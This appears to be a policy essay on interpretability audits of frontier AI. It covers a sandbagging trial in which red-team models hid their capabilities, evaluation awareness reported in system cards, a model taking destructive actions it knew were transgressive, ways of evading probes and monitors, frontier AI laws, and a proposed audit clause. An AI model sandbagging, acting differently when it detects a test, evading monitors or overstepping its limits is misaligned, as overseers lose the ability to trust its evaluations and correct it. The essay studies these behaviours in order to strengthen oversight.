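The blue team concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team also put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. One of these was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team already had the original for comparison and knew it was benign. Because the padded copy was larger, the team expected it to be more capable and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

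The result does not prove that the team was worse than chance, because coin flips would get one or none of the models right about 19% of the time. The team also had a reason to accuse models confidently, since it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging. But the result does not suggest that the team was better than chance.

The team's probes did better than the team itself. The team had trained the probes on true and false statements, instructing the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar scored high for deception across many tests, more consistently than any other model, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

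The blue team had reasons to doubt its probes. The red team had given two of the models a habit of using double negatives, which falsely triggered the probes. A third model looked deceptive only because the blue team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, as the researchers found afterwards. The probes did not work at all on Oak, the other sandbagging model. The blue team caught this failure by telling Oak to underperform and noticing that the deception score did not rise. An audit rule could require this easy check for any probe, since a tool that misses a fault the auditor has just induced cannot support a clean report.

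In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, then measured the score again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team identified it as sandbagging. The team now had two of the five models right, Cedar and one benign model, but had abandoned its earlier correct verdict on Oak. It ran out of time to try the method on the one test that Oak sandbagged. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

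The same training raised some benign models' scores by about 10 points, and by far more on a tic-tac-toe test that a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The training was therefore better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Recovering the ability is enough for many regulatory purposes. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can require the developer to report scores after such training, without having to decide whether sandbagging lowered the earlier scores.

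The trial was too small to estimate error rates, with one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. In the practice round, where the benign models had no distracting habits, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. After the trial, Taylor and colleagues found some suspicious dictionary entries using sparse autoencoders, but it was unclear whether a team that didn't know which models were sandbagging could have used them without making false accusations.

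### What interpretability added to system cards in 2026

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this, and that other methods corroborated the findings. In a separate automated trial, agents looking for a deliberately planted flaw did better with the tool than without it.

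Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. This fault was visible in the model's behaviour, but interpretability tools also showed that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. Clearer instructions are therefore less likely to help than if the model had not recognised the boundary.

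The June card also reports substantial awareness of being tested or graded, some of it unspoken. Signs of attention to grading increased during training and were less common in deployment settings. These findings weaken the evidence from behavioural tests, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it. Anthropic still judged the overall alignment risk low and released the model. The card's summary does not attribute any release decision to interpretability.

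By November, Anthropic was quantifying test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

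cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a strong one, because the 43% cannot be turned into a risk without that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and awareness of a test stops it from misbehaving at all. If it is aware in 43% of them, it misbehaves in 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8%, of the rest, and perhaps in as many real tasks. But if the tools miss many cases and the model is really aware in 95% of transcripts, the figure for the rest is 1 / 0.05, or 20%. How reassuring the audit is depends heavily on how many cases of awareness the tools miss, which neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging trial measured.

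Interpretability tools supply only part of Anthropic's safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. One is the alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work. The other three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way the company trained the models in question. The report makes separate claims about the models' ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit harm. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

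### When several explanations fit one network

Attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem as a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some were bound to come out positive by chance.

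An auditor can easily mistake chance results for signs of hidden behaviour. If a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features and each has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about 100 will. Running the same search on a network with random weights, or on an earlier model that the auditor trusts, would show how many suspicious features to expect in a model without hidden behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues also raise the issue of identifiability, which is whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation. In the three-field lender example, it might not. Suppose the lender uses a small neural network, and one neuron is active for the applicants (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) and inactive for (0,0,0) and (0,1,1). One auditor labels it "protected attribute", because it is active exactly when A = 1. Another labels it "income and the third field differ", because it is active exactly when I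 and T differ. Both labels fit every real applicant. Switching the neuron off would show whether the decisions depend on it, but would not help the auditors choose between the labels.

The same difficulty applies to measures of test awareness. An internal signal that appears in every safety test might represent "this is a test" or "this is a moral dilemma in unusually tidy prose". If every test in the audit is a tidy moral dilemma, the results can't distinguish between the two. The auditor of a language model can, however, write an untidy test or collect a tidy dilemma from real use, and see which one produces the signal. The lender's auditor lacks this option, having no real applicants on whom the labels disagree.

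This worry is narrower than Bordt and colleagues' claim that a complex model's decision has no single true reason. Two explanations of a network can both be right if one is more detailed than the other. They conflict in a way that matters to an audit when they predict different behaviour in a situation that could arise. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. An audit report that followed this advice would state which rival explanations the auditor considered and what evidence ruled them out.

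### How quickly the preferred tools change

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, an auditor has to separate the concepts before interpreting the neurons' activity, and sparse autoencoders were a way to do that.

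In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, including a circuit Cammarata had helped to find. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that these figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity.

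A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the word "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

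The return to neurons is in dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. An auditor could then concentrate on the few that remained. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needs for each token rises about twentyfold. The number matters more to an auditor because each of those neurons needs an explanation, and frontier models are likely to be larger still.

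Tools that describe activity in words are changing just as fast. Natural language autoencoders appeared in May 2026, and by November *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) had introduced a competing method. It generates sample texts that should produce a given pattern of activity, and an auditor can check each text by running it through the model and measuring the result. Feng reports that these texts reproduce a model's activity better than those of a natural language autoencoder, and that the two methods are about equally good at identifying the concept behind a given direction. The check shows whether a text produces the activity, but the auditor still has to work out what the texts that do so have in common.

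The two tools came out six months apart, but the draft annex on medicine manufacturing will take about a year and a half to go from consultation to publication on EMA's current timetable. Drafters working at that pace on a rule for frontier models in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders, which gave the agent in AuditBench little benefit on any type of model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This requires both versions, and an outside auditor can usually get the original only from the developer. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that relied on behavioural tests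 could therefore have reported in good faith that the knowledge was gone.

### The case for several imperfect tools

Defenders of interpretability audits can accept most of these results and still argue that the tools are worth using, because inconclusive evidence can still be useful. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and a poor tool flags half of the flawed models and a quarter of the sound ones. A clean result from this tool lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 7%. But if three such tools err independently, clean results from all three lower it to about 3%, and warnings from all three raise it to about 47%.

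AuditBench gives some support for combining tools. One of its black-box tools gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. The agent did slightly worse overall with these transcripts than with chat alone, but it succeeded on different models. When a model habitually deferred to users who were wrong, the agent found the habit in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts and 17 with chat alone. When a model withheld information to protect animals, the agent succeeded 37 times with the transcripts and 60 times with chat alone. An auditor who ran both investigations separately and pooled the findings would miss fewer flaws than with either one, but would have more false leads to check.

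The same trial shows that the tools' errors are not always independent. Almost every tool struggled with the models trained with sample conversations and penalties for admissions. If three tools all miss the same kind of flaw, the second and third clean results add no information, and the probability in the example stays at about 7%. Combining tools that work differently, such as a probe, extra training and a search with varied prompts, makes them less likely to miss the same flaws.

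A tool may also miss hidden behaviour if the developer has used it in training. Taylor and colleagues, who barred their red team from training against white-box tools, note that developers can train models to evade monitors of their internals. Defenders therefore recommend keeping some tools out of training and using them only to check the finished model. An outsider cannot confirm from the model alone that a tool was kept out of training, so the auditor needs the training records or its own tool that the developer has not seen.

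A regulator would need to know each tool's detection and false positive rates on models like the one under audit to put real numbers into the calculation above. AuditBench measured detection but not false positives, and the sandbagging trial's main round included only three models that were not sandbagging. Both used models well behind the current frontier. Developers could supply some of the missing data by planting flaws in copies of their latest models and giving outside auditors a mix of altered and unaltered copies.

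## What frontier AI laws ask auditors to establish

No frontier AI law yet requires anyone to measure how often an audit finds planted flaws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, a bill called the FRONTIER Act is before the US Congress, and the EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Neither the three state laws nor the bill names interpretability or any other technique for examining a model. The EU code lists the kinds of access that interpretability tools need but does not require an interpretability audit.

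These texts do not specify a technique, so they avoid the main weakness of a rule that names SHAP. Under the state laws, however, for the most part a developer only has to show that it followed its own plan.

### What each text requires

The three state laws apply mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a weapon, doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evading its developer's control. Interpretability is most relevant to evading control, because a model with a hidden objective might behave well until it had a chance to escape.

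The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law requires none.

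The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require an audit. It lists the same ten subjects for a framework as California's law but requires developers to cover them "in detail". It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance. The law firm briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer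 can forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

SB 315 mentions materials but not the model itself. An auditor who wanted to run interpretability tools would have to argue that the weights count as materials and that the audit requires them. A ban on copying could also hinder the use of these tools, since they need recordings of the model's activity.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and report to the government and the developer at least every six months. It would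 have access to personnel, systems and unredacted records, and its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September OpenAI endorsed parts of it, including the independent audits, according to CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, confirms that this clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill passed, the federal compliance audit could replace the Illinois one.

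In the EU, the AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Developers can voluntarily sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and decides before release whether the model meets them. The developer's methods often have to be at least state of the art.

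The Code's third appendix covers evaluations. According to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they have already proven the model comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need adequate access, for example to the model's activations, gradients and written reasoning, and to versions with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers must also test in ways that minimise deception by the model, according to the same institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The appendix suggests techniques such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering but does not require any particular one.

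| Text | What someone has to establish | Who checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer published a framework and followed it | The attorney general, in court | None specified |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same, with a more detailed framework | A new state office and the attorney general | None specified |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer met the law's framework and reporting duties | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary |
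| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer followed its framework | An independent auditor, yearly | Materials, records, personnel and systems |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer's safeguards are adequate | A licensed verifier, at least every six months | The same, unredacted |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has justified | The developer, outside evaluators in most cases, and the EU's AI Office | Activations, gradients and written reasoning, among others |

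The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had powers of its own since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). Article 92 lets it seek access to a model through an ordinary query interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Office could therefore commission an interpretability audit itself, even though the Code does not require one.

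All four American texts require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. They exclude deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible, because otherwise developers would have to report every successful stress test. But if an auditor using interpretability tools found deception during such a test, the regulator might learn of it only from the audit report or the developer's own risk summary.

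### Checking the developer's promises and checking the model

Suppose one developer promises three kinds of safety test in its framework and runs two of them, while another promises one kind and runs it. The first would fail a compliance audit that the second would pass, even though the first tested its model more thoroughly. A cautious lawyer would advise developers to promise less, because California and New York can both fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for later violations.

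An interpretability audit can similarly be reduced to a compliance check. If a framework states that a team "will review the model's internal activity before release", the compliance auditor needs to see only the team's report and a signature. The auditor does not need access to the model, and the review would pass even if its tools never found anything.

A compliance audit can still catch a developer that skipped tests to meet a launch date. Auditors can usually determine compliance from documents, so two competent auditors should agree. In Illinois, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

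The audit in SB 315 may require more than its label suggests, because it covers the Act's whole section on frameworks, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has stated that its model has no hidden objective, an auditor could reasonably conclude that checking compliance means checking the evidence for that statement. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit covers only the framework, so an auditor has less reason to look beyond it.

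The licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have to answer a much harder question. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill provides no method for weighing them. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths could pass if the verifier expected it to save more than 100 lives. An interpretability audit could help estimate the 1%, but it wouldn't help estimate the benefits or decide whether such a trade is acceptable.

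The bill does give verifiers a reason to be careful. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. If new information led it to conclude that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to issue a new report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. This could apply if researchers showed that an interpretability tool behind the finding misses the relevant kind of flaw.

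### Where a method could still become fixed

Named tools will most likely appear first in developers' frameworks. If a framework promised a scan with sparse autoencoders before every release, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. The developer could drop the promise by revising the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. This would make it easy to abandon a tool, whether it was outdated or had started to produce unwelcome results.

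Auditors' standards could lock in methods for much longer. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit both rely on what auditors generally accept. Professional bodies have written detailed standards for financial auditing over many decades, but frontier AI has nothing comparable. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI verifiers, and that a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from the market. If the first published standard listed particular tools, an auditor in Illinois could cite it as generally accepted and use only those tools.

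The FRONTIER Act would require each prospective verifier to file a plan that lists its benchmarks, technologies and methods and explains how it will keep them current. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Because every report would have to describe the verifier's methods, the developer could learn them from the first report and prepare its model for them before the second, six months later. To prevent this, a verifier could commit in its plan to using a broad set of tools and choosing among them without notice.

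The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Its definition of wilful misconduct excludes verifiers that followed the law and all applicable government recommendations. If the government recommended a particular probe, using it would therefore help to protect a verifier from liability, much as using the scoring methods in US credit rules protects lenders.

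The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to apply any relevant methods the department had published, and attach the results, before finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If those methods detected no such risk, a suspension based on newer evidence would be harder to defend in court.

In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Several interpretability tools could become popular and then fall out of use in that time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide, so an outdated example in it could spread well beyond Europe.

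Court rulings could also lock in particular methods. All three state laws excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announces that it found no hidden objective in a model that later turns out to have one, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for the developer to rely on its tools. Other developers would probably treat the ruling as a list of acceptable tools.

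A court might also require more than the industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios for receiving weather forecasts. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A future court could apply the same reasoning to an interpretability tool that no law required.

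### Who decides what counts as safe

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports leaving the choice of methods to developers. It argues that early rules may entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 addresses both risks by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. This is a large gap because SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to examine a model.

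Martino Lena objects that open-ended duties let developers define safety for themselves. One example comes from OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could carry out dangerous requests. When the model refused, OpenAI counted the refusal as a completed task, assuming the model could have done it. A model that completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refused 50 and failed 20 would score 80% under this rule and 30% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI made the more cautious choice and disclosed it, but did not separate this value judgement from the technical details around it.

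As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements. In an interpretability audit, for example, someone has to choose how strong an internal signal must be before it counts as suspicious. Each developer would record what it chose at each point and why, and the Office could compare the answers. The proposal would not ensure that developers choose well, but it would let a regulator challenge choices it might otherwise not know about.

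The Carnegie report and Martino Lena would both let developers choose their methods, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Martino Lena would set the questions that developers must answer. This is also the most promising approach for interpretability, because questions about error rates and access are likely to remain relevant longer than any particular tool.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside AI companies, and he proposed giving government the power to block risky training. An evaluator inside the company could learn things a visitor would struggle to establish, such as whether developers had trained the model against the auditor's tools. But evaluators who work beside the people they assess may lose some independence,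 so rules on pay and conflicts of interest would matter even more.

Voluntary access is a weak substitute for such a law. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and committed to embedded evaluators only days later.

Other proposals would grade audits by how much assurance they provide, from a short review to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Financial auditors already report different levels of assurance. After a limited review, they say only that they noticed nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong, while a full audit supports an opinion that the accounts are fair. For frontier models, grades would discourage a developer from presenting a two-week review through a query interface as equivalent to months of work with the weights. But grades based only on access and effort would be misleading,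 since the team in the sandbagging trial misjudged most of its models despite working long hours.

Some in the industry consider even the existing proposals too burdensome. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

### A clause for an interpretability audit

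The clause below specifies what an interpretability report must contain and lets the auditor choose the tools. A legislature could add it to a law like SB 315, or a regulator could include it in minimum requirements for audits.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall obtain a report from an independent auditor, who shall choose the tools and need not disclose them in advance. The report shall state:

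1. the kind of hidden objective the auditor looked for, the situations the search covered, and whether the auditor found one;
2. how many planted objectives of that kind the same team found in a blind trial on altered copies of the audited model, or of one with similar capabilities, and how many unaltered copies it wrongly flagged, using the same tools, access and hours per model;
3. which versions of the model, internal activity and training records the developer made available, and what it refused;
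4. which kinds of hidden objective and which innocent explanations the auditor could not rule out, and any sign that the model recognised the audit;
5. the result of every other interpretability audit that the developer commissioned on this model or its earlier versions.

An organiser independent of both the developer and the auditor shall design the trial and use more than one training method to plant the objectives. The report covers only the audited version, and a clean report does not excuse a failure in use.

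Each item prevents a way of making a weak audit look strong. Without the first, an auditor could report "no hidden objectives found" after searching for flattery but not sabotage. The second requires an independent organiser because a developer could plant flaws that are easy to find, and several training methods because AuditBench found that a tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

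The fifth item prevents a developer from commissioning several audits and publishing only a clean one. Suppose a model has a hidden objective that any one audit has a 60% chance of finding. If the developer commissioned three independent audits and could choose which to publish, the chance of getting at least one clean report would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

A report under this clause might read as follows. The auditors looked for a concealed objective of weakening human oversight during coding and research tasks, and found none. In the trial, they found the planted objective in 24 of 40 altered copies and wrongly reported an objective in 4 of 20 unaltered copies. The developer provided the weights and most training records but withheld the records from the final month. The auditors could not rule out an objective that appears only in tasks lasting several days, or one that their tools could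 not detect because of how the model was trained.

The trial would be the main expense. The sandbagging trial allowed 32 person-hours per model in its first phase. At that rate, 60 copies would take 1,920 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Automated auditors would reduce the cost, provided they also carried out the real audit. Some of the altered copies would deliberately be given harmful objectives, so the organiser would have to keep the copies secure and delete them afterwards.

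### What a clean result means if the tools find 60% of planted flaws

The two rates from the trial show how far a clean result should change a regulator's estimate:

odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

In the sample report, the detection rate is 24/40, or 60%, and the false positive rate is 4/20, or 20%. The multiplier is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so a clean result halves the odds of a flaw. If the regulator had put the probability of a flaw at 10%, the odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:18, or a probability of 5.3%.

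Nobody knows the right starting probability for a frontier model, so the table uses three. The last column shows what happens if the tools find only 30% of real flaws because these are harder to find than planted ones.

| Probability of a flaw before the audit | After a clean result, 60% detection | After a clean result, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% |

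A clean report provides very little assurance if detection of real flaws is only half as good as in the trial, and the trial cannot show whether it is.

The detection rate is uncertain. Finding 24 of 40 planted flaws is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from 43% to 75%. A clean result therefore lowers a starting probability of 10% to between 7.3% (if the true rate is 43%) and 3.4% (if it is 75%), even if the false positive rate is exactly right and real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones.

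A report that gave only the detection rate would not show how much a clean result should change the odds. If the same team had also flagged 12 of the 20 unaltered copies, the multiplier would be 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and a clean result would not change the odds. The developer could still advertise that its auditors find 60% of hidden objectives.

Small risks also add up over many releases. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of a flaw and all ten passed, the chance that at least one was flawed would still be about 42%, compared with 65% if nobody had audited them. An audit that finds some flaws can also miss others. If auditors find three separate flaws in a model, and their tools detect 60% of such flaws, the best guess is that the model has about five, with two still undetected. A developer that fixed the three and released the model without a new audit would probably release it with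 the other two.

The tools would have to find about 93% of flaws to lower a starting probability of 10% to 1% with the same false positive rate. The best tool in AuditBench found only 58%.
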